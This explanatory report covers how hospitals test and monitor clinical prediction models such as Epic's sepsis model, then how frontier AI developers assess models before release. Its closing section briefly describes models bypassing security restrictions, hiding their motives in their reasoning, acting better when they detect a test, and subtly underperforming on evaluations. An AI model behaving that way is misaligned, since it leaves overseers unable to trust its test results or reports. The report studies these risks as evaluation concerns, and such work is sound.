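The quickest way for a hospital to find out whether a model is worth more effort is to run it on past records and compare its scores with what happened to the patients. The hospital should not test the model on the same patients it used for retraining, because the model may have learned patterns specific to them. At Mass General Brigham, the team retrained the model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023 and tested it on patients from 2024.

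The choice of which patients to exclude can also distort a test, whether it uses past or live data. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if a complete blood count is not yet available, because these scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30.1% of all sepsis cases.

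The 60% sensitivity applies only to the remaining patients, not to all sepsis cases. If the excluded patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases (0.60 × 0.699) and 54% of Emory's. Doctors may already have suspected sepsis in many of the excluded patients, so an alert might not have helped them much.

Including many low-risk patients can also make a model look better, because a model can fairly easily score a patient with sepsis above one with a sprained ankle. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home. The AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department. A hospital that wants alerts on its wards should look at the results for admitted patients separately.

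The largest drop appeared when researchers changed the unit they scored. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. The model ran silently, and the hospitals had not retrained it. Its AUROC was 0.86 when scored by encounter and 0.62 when scored by individual prediction.

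For example, a patient's score might go above the threshold on Monday, fall back on Tuesday and rise again on Wednesday morning, a few hours before she develops sepsis. The encounter-level analysis counts her as a success and leaves out Monday's false alarm, because the researchers used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis. For patients without sepsis, they used the highest score from the whole stay, but the median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so there was little time for a high score to occur.

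For the prediction-level analysis, the researchers checked, for each hour, whether a high score in the previous two hours preceded sepsis in the next eight. Under this analysis, Monday's alarm counts as an error.

The drop was much smaller at Mass General Brigham, where the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.84, also using an eight-hour window. Retraining may explain part of the difference. The method probably matters too, because Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour since admission and averaged the results. Sepsis and high scores were both most common soon after arrival, so a model can do well in a pooled analysis partly by scoring new arrivals higher than patients who have been in hospital for days. That does not help when the analysis compares patients at the same hour of their stay.

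The encounter-level result is still suitable for a decision that staff make once, such as adding a patient to a watch list.

### Silent evaluation

Past records can be more complete than the data a model receives in real time. For example, an archive may list a lab result under the time a nurse drew the blood, although the result reached the software two hours later. A test on the archive would then give the model information it would not have had in live use. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends a silent phase to check whether the data are available and arrive on time, how well the model is calibrated and how many alerts it would send. Stanford ran a silent phase for 12 models that predict lab results, and *DEPLOYR* reports that their performance on live data varied, which supports testing each model separately.

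A silent evaluation also prevents alerts from influencing the outcome used to judge them, a problem that is hard to fix after launch. Suppose an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason. Those orders may make the patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition, and the alert then counts as correct. Wong and colleagues recognised this risk in their study, since the second version was already sending alerts at all four systems. The share of patients with sepsis did not change significantly after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring.

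They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care. A hospital has its best chance of a clean test before it first switches a model on.

The second version did much better than the first at identifying sepsis before doctors had acted. When Wong and colleagues counted only the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. In the earlier test at Michigan, the first version's AUROC on a similar measure was 0.47.

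Dutta and colleagues also write that performance did not fall significantly when they counted only predictions from before clinicians recognised sepsis. However, in their results, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions from before the first lactate order. A lactate test is often an early sign that a doctor is worried, so a panel should give this result more weight than Dutta and colleagues do in their summary.

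Staff must not be able to see the model's scores during the test, and the test must last long enough to include a useful number of cases. Mass General Brigham's test ran for 24 weeks and included 5,832 cases that met the Sepsis-3 definition. A small hospital might see only a few dozen cases in that time.

### Choosing the threshold

Tuttle and colleagues report that Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of the second version. At Michigan, this would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases in the analysis, because catching 60% required a threshold of 14. At Emory, where a threshold of 37 was enough to catch 60%, a threshold of 25 would have caught more cases but raised more false alarms. The same score therefore meant different things at different systems, even though all four had retrained the model.

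Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, and that no threshold gave a positive predictive value above 50%.

Researchers often choose a threshold with a statistical rule that balances sensitivity and specificity. At Mass General Brigham, the rule gave a threshold of 9, which caught 82% of sepsis cases but flagged 21% of all encounters. There were about 33 encounters without sepsis for every one with it. One percentage point of sensitivity meant about 58 cases, and one point of specificity meant about 1,930 false alarms. Weighting the two equally therefore means accepting about 33 extra false alarms to catch one more case.

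That may be a good trade if staff only need to look at the patient for a minute, but not if they will start treatment. The panel should decide this for itself, using the number of extra cases and false alarms at each threshold. It may also want different thresholds for different parts of the hospital. For patients admitted from the emergency department, the same rule gave a threshold of 18, where the PPV was about 20% but the model flagged 36% of these patients.

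### Checking subgroups

A threshold that works well on average can work badly for some patients. Tuttle and colleagues found that, at the threshold of 25, the model caught 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34 and 67% in those over 69. It also raised a false alarm for about 32% of the older patients without sepsis, compared with fewer than 1% of the younger ones. The youngest group had only 54 sepsis cases, so the 35% is imprecise, but the difference in false alarms is far too large to be due to chance.

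Small numbers were a bigger problem in an audit at Stanford. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) examines two models that estimate a patient's risk of dying within a year, Epic's End-of-Life Index and one built by Stanford. Staff use such estimates to decide which patients to ask about the care they would want near the end of life.

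The researchers did not want to wait a year to see who died, so they asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a set period. A patient counted as a true case if the doctor said no. This method is quick, but it measures how well the model agrees with doctors, not how accurately it predicts deaths. In earlier studies, doctors answering this question identified between 12% and 93% of the patients who died.

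Among hospitalised cancer patients, Epic's model had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 88% but caught only 28 of 105 cases (27%). It caught 2 of 22 cases among Hispanic patients whose race the hospital had recorded as "Other", and none of the 13 cases among men in that group. A panel that looked only at the PPV would have missed the low overall sensitivity and the gap between groups.

However, 13 cases are few. If the model's true sensitivity for these men were 27%, it would have about a 2% chance of missing all 13. The researchers checked many groups, so one such result could occur by chance. Some patients also appeared more than once because they had returned to hospital. The finding is a good reason to collect more data, but it does not establish how often the model misses Hispanic men.

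The audit was not designed to answer that question. Its sample size was calculated for checking the model's overall calibration, which required only 19 cancer patients. Measuring a sensitivity of about 27% to within ten percentage points would take about 76 cancer patients in each group.

The comparison between the two models was not fully fair either. The Stanford model appeared far more sensitive, catching 89% of cases among cancer patients, but the doctors could see its flags while they answered the question, and one had occasionally consulted a flag for patients with rarer cancers. In primary care, doctors judged the risk of death over two years, while Epic's model predicted it over one. Lu and colleagues reported that Epic's model identified about a quarter as many expected deaths as the doctors did, but some of that gap would have appeared even if both had been right.

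After seeing the results, the clinicians and programme leads involved answered in all ten survey responses that overall and subgroup performance would affect their decision to use a model. This is rare direct evidence that test results matter to the people who decide, although the respondents had also co-authored the audit.

### Counting alerts

The last step before launch is to turn the percentages into a daily workload. Michigan's part of the study by Wong and colleagues lasted 120 days and included 1,345 stays with sepsis and 31,297 without. At the threshold for 60% sensitivity, the model would have flagged about 807 stays with sepsis and 5,320 without, or about 51 patients a day, about seven of them with sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold of 9 would have flagged about 250 patients a day across nine hospitals, about 29 of them with sepsis.

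These figures count each patient once. A nurse who responded to every score above the threshold would have made 69 evaluations at Michigan, or 24 at Emory, to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours.

Hospitals often mute alerts for several hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues found that muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. Muting can also silence a correct alert. Suppose the model raises an alert at 2:00 a.m. and the patient develops sepsis at noon. If alerts count as correct only within eight hours before sepsis, the 2:00 a.m. alert is false, and muting after it would silence a correct alert at 6:00 a.m. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

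A panel should test the alert settings that staff will use. It can then compare the number of alerts with the time staff have to respond on each shift, including nights and weekends.

### Whether ordinary hospitals can do this

Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said in 2024 that he did not know of "a single health system in the U.S." capable of the necessary validation. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* reported both this remark and his call for continuous monitoring after launch. He may have been right if he meant validation and monitoring together. But Mass General Brigham ran its silent evaluation that same year, so at least one large system could do the testing that comes before approval.

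Lu and colleagues spent an average of only 115 hours on the audit in each of three parts of the hospital, or about three weeks for one full-time person, and estimated that they could repeat it in 75 hours. However, the work was spread over eight to ten months and relied on Stanford's data systems and on staff with access to several sources of data. Sanford Health, which runs 48 medical centres in the Midwest, also tests new AI products itself. David Newman, one of its medical leaders, told Axios that this took a great deal of resources and was hardly sustainable for smaller systems. Independent hospitals are already much less likely than others to test their models.

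Small hospitals also have too few cases to measure a model's performance precisely in a few months, and more staff would not change that. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 sepsis cases between them in 24 weeks, or about 50 each. If a model catches 30 of 50 cases, its measured sensitivity is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 46% to 74%. The hospital would need several years of data to get a precise estimate, and Epic might have replaced the model by then.

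Shared testing can help by pooling cases from many hospitals. In 2024, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, was planning a network of "assurance labs". The labs would have no commercial ties to vendors and would test models on data representative of a region's patients. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* gives hospitals and developers common methods for testing sepsis models, which could make their results easier to compare. Health AI Partnership offers technical help to hospitals with few resources.

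A shared lab could tell a hospital whether a model generally works well and whether it works badly for some groups. It could not easily set the hospital's threshold, because the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across just four systems. It also could not know how quickly the hospital's own laboratory returns blood counts, which affects how many patients have a reliable score in the first hour.

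Vendors can also supply tools. Epic provides the design of the second model and lets hospitals retrain it, although staff at Mass General Brigham still had to match the model's inputs to their own records. Vendors' figures are not always too optimistic. Dutta and colleagues report that Epic's own tests found a PPV of 14% to 20% at a sensitivity of 60%, and they measured 20%. Hospitals could therefore have known from Epic's figures that at least four in five flagged patients would not have sepsis.

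A vendor's testing tool can limit a hospital to the vendor's choices about how to test a model. If the tool uses only one definition of sepsis and scores each stay once, a hospital can run it correctly and still learn nothing about repeated alerts or late warnings. Hospitals should look for tools that let them change the definition, the exclusions and the threshold, and that export the counts so that others can check them.

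A small hospital can still do the cheapest and most local part of the testing itself. It can run the model silently for a few weeks, count how many patients would trigger an alert at several thresholds, and have a doctor read the charts of 50 flagged patients. If eight of them had sepsis, the true PPV is probably between 8% and 29%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that a vendor's claim of 50% does not hold there. Sensitivity is harder to measure because the missed cases are scattered among thousands of patients without alerts, so the hospital would have to rely mainly on pooled results for that.

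## Showing that a model helps, and watching it after approval

A model can pass all these tests and still do very little for patients. Suppose it correctly flags 40 of a hospital's 50 sepsis cases. Doctors may already be treating 25 of those 40 patients. Staff may dismiss the alerts for another eight because most earlier alerts were false. For three more, a nurse may see the alert but find no doctor free to order antibiotics. The model has then sped up treatment for four patients, some of whom would have recovered anyway.

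*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023.

Panels rarely have evidence on whether a model helps. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* covers 11 studies of machine-learning alerts, only three of which measured what happened to patients or their care. In *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026) examined 275 publications and found measures of workflow or process in only 13.

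### Ways to measure benefit

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients' alerts the staff can see. The two groups are otherwise alike on average, so a difference too large to be luck comes from the alert and whatever the hospital introduced with it. The trial doesn't show which of these worked, or whether they would work elsewhere. If the same doctors treat both groups, they may apply habits learned from the alerts to patients without them, which makes the benefit look smaller.

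In a staggered rollout, a hospital switches the model on in one ward after another, ideally in random order. During the rollout, some wards have the model and others do not, so analysts can separate its effect from that of a bad flu season that affects every ward. Every ward eventually gets the model, which makes the design easier for staff to accept. With only six or eight wards, though, a change in one of them, such as a new head nurse, can distort the result.

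A before-and-after comparison is the cheapest design and the weakest, because the effects of anything else that changed can be mistaken for the model's. In *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*, a talk to Ohio hospitals, Tarabichi (2021) listed several problems with such studies of sepsis alerts. People work more carefully when they know someone is watching, deaths from sepsis tend to fall over time anyway, and a new process can lead doctors to diagnose more sepsis.

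Diagnosing more patients can lower a disease's death rate without saving anyone. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis and 20 die. After it introduces an alert, doctors also diagnose 50 patients with milder cases, two of whom die. The death rate falls from 20% to about 15% (22 of 150), even though the same 22 patients would have died without the alert.

This makes pooled results hard to interpret. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. But according to Tarabichi, most of the data supporting such systems came from before-and-after studies.

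### The MetroHealth trial

Tarabichi led a randomised trial of the first Epic sepsis model at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland. The hospital first ran the model silently in its emergency department for nine months. Among patients with a suspected infection, it flagged 89.5% of those who died or spent three days in intensive care, with a PPV of 27%. The alert came before antibiotics 53.6% of the time, so it had some chance of speeding up treatment. The planning committee was still unsure whether the model would help and chose to randomise.

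The last digit of each patient's internal ID number determined which of two groups they were in. In one group, an alert put a flag on the department's patient board and sent a message to the emergency pharmacists. Cheney's *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis* describes how a pharmacist then reviewed the chart and spoke to the doctor. If they suspected sepsis, the pharmacist sped up the blood tests, antibiotics and fluids. In the other group, the software recorded the alert but didn't show it to anyone.

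Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, reported the main results for 598 patients from August to December 2019, and Tarabichi's talk gave the rest:

| | Alert shown (285 patients) | Alert hidden (313 patients) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours | 0.039 |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, out of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 0.011 |
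| Median length of stay | 3.2 days | 4.0 days | 0.12 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 17 (6.0%) | 31 (9.9%) | 0.077 |
| Return to hospital or emergency department within 28 days | 70 (24.6%) | 96 (30.7%) | 0.096 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the alert had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The first two results meet that standard and the other three do not, though all five favour the alert. Antibiotic use was about the same in both groups, so the faster treatment did not come from giving antibiotics to more people.

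Case Western Reserve University, where Tarabichi teaches, announced that the study showed better survival and shorter hospital stays, but the trial was too small to establish either. Its death rates are compatible with anything from about eight fewer deaths per 100 patients to slightly more deaths. The trial would have needed about 730 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in death rates as large as the observed difference.

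It also tested the model and the pharmacists together. The median time between a doctor ordering antibiotics and the patient receiving them fell from 0.7 to 0.4 hours, probably mostly because of the pharmacist. A hospital that switches on the alert without involving its pharmacists should expect a smaller gain.

The trial used the same version of the model that did so badly at Michigan. Tarabichi attributed the different result to MetroHealth using it only in the emergency department, defining sepsis differently, and measuring how much it added to doctors' care. A mediocre model can apparently help if its alerts reach someone who can act on them. Epic had no role in the trial beyond supplying information about the model. But MetroHealth was evaluating its own programme, and Tarabichi disclosed funding and consulting fees from Danaher, a diagnostics company.

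A second randomised trial shows that an alert can add little where care is already fast. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes the trial, which analysed 574 patients with sepsis at a Thai hospital. With a machine-learning alert, the share who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46.

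### TREWS and Cleveland Clinic

The best-known evidence that a sepsis model saves lives comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. The 2022 study monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports the study's main result, an adjusted death rate 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

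The study compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed quickly with patients whose alert nobody confirmed in time, but it did not assign them to these groups at random. A doctor may confirm quickly because the sepsis is obvious and easy to treat, or because the ward is quiet that night, and either could improve a patient's chances without any help from the software. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured but could not adjust for unmeasured ones. The result is good evidence that patients do better when staff respond promptly, and weaker evidence that installing TREWS reduces deaths.

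Later accounts often drop this distinction. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial that showed reduced mortality. Cleveland Clinic (2025) wrote in a news release that the model's performance and high adoption "led to" the reduction.

The strongest claims come from people with a stake in them. Bayesian Health sells the technology, and the clinic's release describes the 2022 papers as the company's own publications. The FDA cleared the company's sepsis tool in 2026, and Healthcare Dive quotes the company's summary that patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the tool's alerts in time.

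A press release announced that Cleveland Clinic was extending Bayesian Health's software from 13 hospitals to the rest of its hospitals in Ohio and Florida. It gave figures from one pilot site, Fairview Hospital, where the software had run on more than 3,330 patients. Compared with older rule-based alerts, the software produced a tenth as many false alerts, identified 46% more cases, and flagged seven times as many cases before patients received antibiotics. The release discloses at the end that Cleveland Clinic has invested in Bayesian Health and may profit from the company's sales.

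These are large improvements in alert quality. But the release gives no counts, so the sevenfold rise could be from 3 cases to 21 or from 30 to 210. It also gives no data on deaths, lengths of stay or treatment times from the pilot, and says only that earlier alerts gave "an opportunity to accelerate time to therapy". A panel elsewhere could use the release as a reason to run its own pilot, but not as evidence that patients benefit.

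People also mix up figures like these when they repeat them. *Clinical Domain*, a chapter of an online guide for academic medical centres, says that Cleveland Clinic's results came from more than 760,000 patient encounters. That number is from the 2022 papers, and the Fairview pilot was less than 0.5% as large.

### An opioid screener in Wisconsin

The University of Wisconsin's hospital tested a model that reads clinical notes to find patients who may have opioid use disorder. When a clinician opens a flagged patient's chart, an alert suggests a consultation with the addiction specialists. *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2024) compared March to October 2023, when the screener was running, with the same months of the two previous years. The study covered 51,760 hospitalisations.

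The study mainly tested whether using the screener would reduce consultations, and it did not. Specialists saw 1.51% of patients with the screener and 1.35% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The result that attracted attention was a secondary one. Among patients who had a consultation, the share readmitted within 30 days fell from 13.7% to 7.9%, or 47% lower odds after adjustment. Across all hospitalised adults, the readmission rate did not change.

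Afshar and colleagues compared everyone who had a consultation in 2023 with everyone who had one earlier, but the University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health presented this as a comparison between patients referred by AI and patients referred by clinicians. Only 34 of the 267 consultations in 2023 came directly through the alert. Afshar and colleagues estimated that about 16 readmissions had been avoided. At the old rate, about five of the 34 patients referred through the alert would have been readmitted, so even if none of them were, their consultations would explain less than a third of the estimated reduction.

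The rest could be chance, or a change in which patients the specialists saw. Afshar and colleagues suggest that the alerts served as reminders, so they may also have prompted some clinicians to order a consultation by hand. The software sent 4,328 alerts for 157 hospitalisations, and clinicians dismissed about nine in ten of them without giving a reason.

The team that built the screener also evaluated it. Frimpong and Hlormenu, who had no part in the study, treat the fall in readmissions as an association rather than a demonstrated effect (*Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management*, 2026). The estimate of $6,801 per readmission avoided also leaves out $355,700 in start-up costs. Including them would raise the figure for those eight months to about $29,600, well above the average readmission cost of $16,300 given by Afshar and colleagues,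 though a hospital would normally spread start-up costs over several years.

### Checks after launch

Even good evidence that a model helps covers only a particular period, so panels have to keep checking whether their approval still makes sense, and many do not. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports on a July meeting of about 50 health-system executives, academics and sponsors in Los Angeles. According to the article, almost all health systems now review AI tools before launch, but answers "get thin" when someone asks who is checking the same tool 18 months later.

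One meeting is limited evidence, and in the 2024 national survey, most hospitals with predictive models reported at least some checks after launch. But other sources are consistent with what the meeting showed. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) says that most radiology AI in use lacks robust monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a plan for surveillance after launch.

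Money is one reason. An executive at the Los Angeles meeting said radiology tools had brought permanent costs for training and compliance, none of which appeared in the business case that got them approved. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement says most health systems lack the staff and funds to monitor AI fully.

Stanford Health Care already uses a framework with three parts, which Keyes, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*: system integrity, performance and impact. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends weekly or monthly reviews, with extra ones after an incident, a sudden shift in performance or a software update. A panel approving a sepsis model could turn this advice into a plan like the following, in which the intervals and triggers are only examples:

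| What to watch | How often | Trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether data and scores arrive | Continuously | Lab results stop reaching the model | Suspend alerts and tell staff |
| Alerts per 100 patients, and share dismissed | Weekly | Alert rate rises by half | Read the charts of 50 flagged patients |
| Sensitivity, PPV and calibration, overall and by patient group | Every few months | PPV falls below the minimum set at approval | Recalibrate, or suspend if that fails |
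| Treatment times and patient outcomes | Yearly | No sign of benefit | Retire the model |

The intervals differ because some problems show up much sooner than others. A hospital with 50 alerts a day would expect about 350 a week, give or take 40, so a rise to 500 would stand out at once. A fall in sensitivity from 60% to 45% is more serious but much harder to see. The hospital would need about 85 sepsis cases to have a good chance of detecting it, which would take most of a year at two cases a week.

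Checking more often does not solve this, because each check can set off a false alarm through random variation. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run monthly, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Dolin and colleagues therefore want hospitals to use formal statistical tests, and to test separately for changes in the data and for declines in performance. If a hospital starts admitting older patients, for example, its data will change, but its model may remain just as accurate.

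A useful alert can also make a model look worse. Suppose that 30 of 100 flagged patients would develop sepsis without treatment, and staff treat ten of them early enough to prevent it. Those ten then count as false alarms, so the measured PPV falls from 30% to 20%. A panel would be wrong to suspend the model on that figure alone. MetroHealth's design avoids this problem because alerts hidden from staff cannot change what happens to patients, but a hospital that already believes its alerts work may be unwilling to hide any.

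Staff complaints can reveal some problems, as when Michigan paused its sepsis alerts early in the pandemic because nurses were getting too many. But the nurses could not have noticed if the model had begun to miss more cases. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) warns that, for generative AI, complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough.

Someone also needs the authority to act on the results. The Digital Medicine Society recommends a named steward for each model and a fixed order of responses: pause, recalibrate, retire. Pausing is also risky if staff depend on the alerts, so the plan should include an alternative.

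### When the vendor updates the model

Updating a model can make much of the evidence a panel accepted out of date. For example, MetroHealth's trial tested the first Epic model, so a hospital installing the second cannot assume the same benefit. The trial's findings on involving pharmacists probably still apply, but the first model's sensitivity, PPV and alert threshold do not, because the second gives different scores to the same patients.

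Leaving a model alone is no safer in the long run. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes how a model loses accuracy as patients and care change if developers rarely update it, but can become unstable if they retrain it too often. Retraining on recent records also brings back the problem of successful alerts. If an alert helped clinicians prevent sepsis, the records show only that the patient never had it, so the new model may learn to give similar patients lower scores.

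Regulators may not review each change. *Clinical Domain* explains that FDA guidance from December 2024 lets the vendor of an AI device specify certain updates in advance and then make them without a new submission. Software outside FDA review isn't limited to updates specified in advance. Jennifer McCaney, UCLA Health's chief innovation officer, told the Los Angeles meeting that nearly every product a health system buys will soon contain AI that updates on the vendor's schedule, and that no health system can monitor all of it.

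A panel can at least limit its approval to a numbered version and use the contract to require the vendor to give notice of changes. For a minor update, the hospital could run the old and new versions on the same stored patient records and count how many patients would gain or lose an alert. A new model or a full retraining calls for another silent evaluation and a new threshold. If the vendor gives no notice, an unexplained jump in the weekly alert count may be the hospital's first sign that the model has changed.

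## What frontier developers look at before releasing a model

A frontier developer knows when its model has changed, because it makes the changes itself. But it has few past cases of serious harm to check its tests against, so the people who decide whether to release the model have to estimate the danger indirectly, mostly from tests that the developer's own staff designed and ran.

Some pre-release tests measure whether a model could do serious harm. Others measure whether safeguards would prevent that harm, or whether the model behaves as people want. Developers also watch what happens when their own staff use a model before the public does.

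### Who writes the evidence and who decides

The rules for these decisions changed during 2026. Anthropic introduced the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February, and OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28. The Google DeepMind column below is based on the company's 2025 framework, which it may have since revised.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
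|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, and a written risk justification | Risk assessment | Safety cases |
| Who decides on release | The chief executive or a designee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | No named person or committee |
| Role of the board or another body | A board committee oversees decisions, and the board can reverse them | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of decisions, and must approve some risk assessments | Not specified |

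OpenAI staff put the test results in a Capabilities Report and the planned protections in a Safeguards Report, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues describe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. For example, if the reasoning assumed that a filter blocks requests for help with pathogens, it might no longer hold if someone found a reliable way around the filter.

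The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board became an independent oversight committee in September 2024, with Zico Kolter as chair, according to the company's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). It can review decisions and demand reports. But the written rules only allow it to look at the evidence and don't require it to do so for every model, so a release could apparently go ahead without any board member reading the two reports.

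Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to share the capability and safeguards reports with the board and the trust. Version 3.4 has them inform both bodies of their decision, which gives those bodies a less clear right to the evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report when it argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

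Days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its own training. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic held that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary. Both companies could have been right, since their models and safeguards differ, but outsiders had no common standard for comparing their evidence.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. The company aimed to tell governments if a model reached one of its critical capability levels and posed a material risk to public safety. It did not commit to publishing its test results.

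### Dangerous-capability tests

A capability threshold is something a model must be able to do before its developer treats it as dangerous. OpenAI has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. A model reaches the second weapons tier if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat.

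For that tier, OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year stops the standard from slipping. If OpenAI instead compared its model with whatever people can use today, including other companies' AI, each new model might seem to give little extra help even as novices became able to do more and more.

Nobody can ethically test whether a novice would succeed in making a weapon, so OpenAI starts with automated tests of related skills. A model that reaches a preset score gets slower and more expensive checks, such as attempts by human experts to draw out the dangerous ability. OpenAI then makes a final "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that possibility.

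A low test score does not always mean that a model lacks a dangerous ability. OpenAI uses some tests to rule out such an ability, but it also treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better tools or prompts. If a model finds a working attack on a well-defended computer in 5% of attempts, it would score about 5% on a test that allows one attempt per computer. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

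METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the intention to draw out a model's full capabilities as a feature that developers' policies share. However, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies on whether they had shown that their methods matched what a realistic attacker could do, and five received zero.

In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its first Astra model might meet the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. After more tests, OpenAI concluded that the model did. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained that this meant the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

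Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described it as the company's most capable broadly released model and announced much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

Crossing the highest threshold therefore did not prevent the release. The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold, and also during development if the model reaches the Critical threshold. The capability tests determine how strong the safeguards must be, and the release decision depends on whether they work.

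### Tests of safeguards

According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's safeguards against misuse aim to resist attempts to get around the model's refusals, detect harmful use, and restrict some abilities to users the company has vetted. Developers test whether refusals hold by attacking their own systems. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses automated attacks to recheck its most advanced models before release.

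None of the 12 companies had set a measurable pass mark for these tests, such as a limit of 1% on successful attacks. Choosing one would not be easy. If testers make 1,000 attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.3%, by the same arithmetic that applied to Pieces Technologies' error rate.

That conclusion holds only for attempts like theirs. Real attacks are not a random sample, because someone who finds a method that works will repeat it and may share it. That method's success rate could be close to 100%.

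Developers use several layers of protection so that one failure does not lead to harm. OpenAI relies on the model's own alignment, limits on the files and networks it can reach, software that blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the combined failure rate only if the layers fail independently. In that case, if a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests, only one in 2,000 gets through both (0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005).

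But this calculation assumes that the two failures are unrelated. A disguise that gets past the model may well get past the filter too. If it does so half the time, one request in 200 gets through, ten times the calculated rate. A panel therefore needs results for the whole system with every layer switched on.

### Alignment tests and internal use

An alignment test checks whether a model does what its users and developers want when it could do something else. OpenAI runs some tests for specific failures, such as bypassing a security restriction. In others, it replays records of staff sessions with Codex, its coding agent, to measure how the new model tends to behave. It also tests how easy the model is to monitor. A model that states in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't.

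A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that it does not always accurately reflect the model's motives, The Next Web reports. A model may also behave better when it detects a test. Even OpenAI's lowest loss-of-control tier includes models that, if prompted, can detect that they are being evaluated and may subtly underperform when told to.

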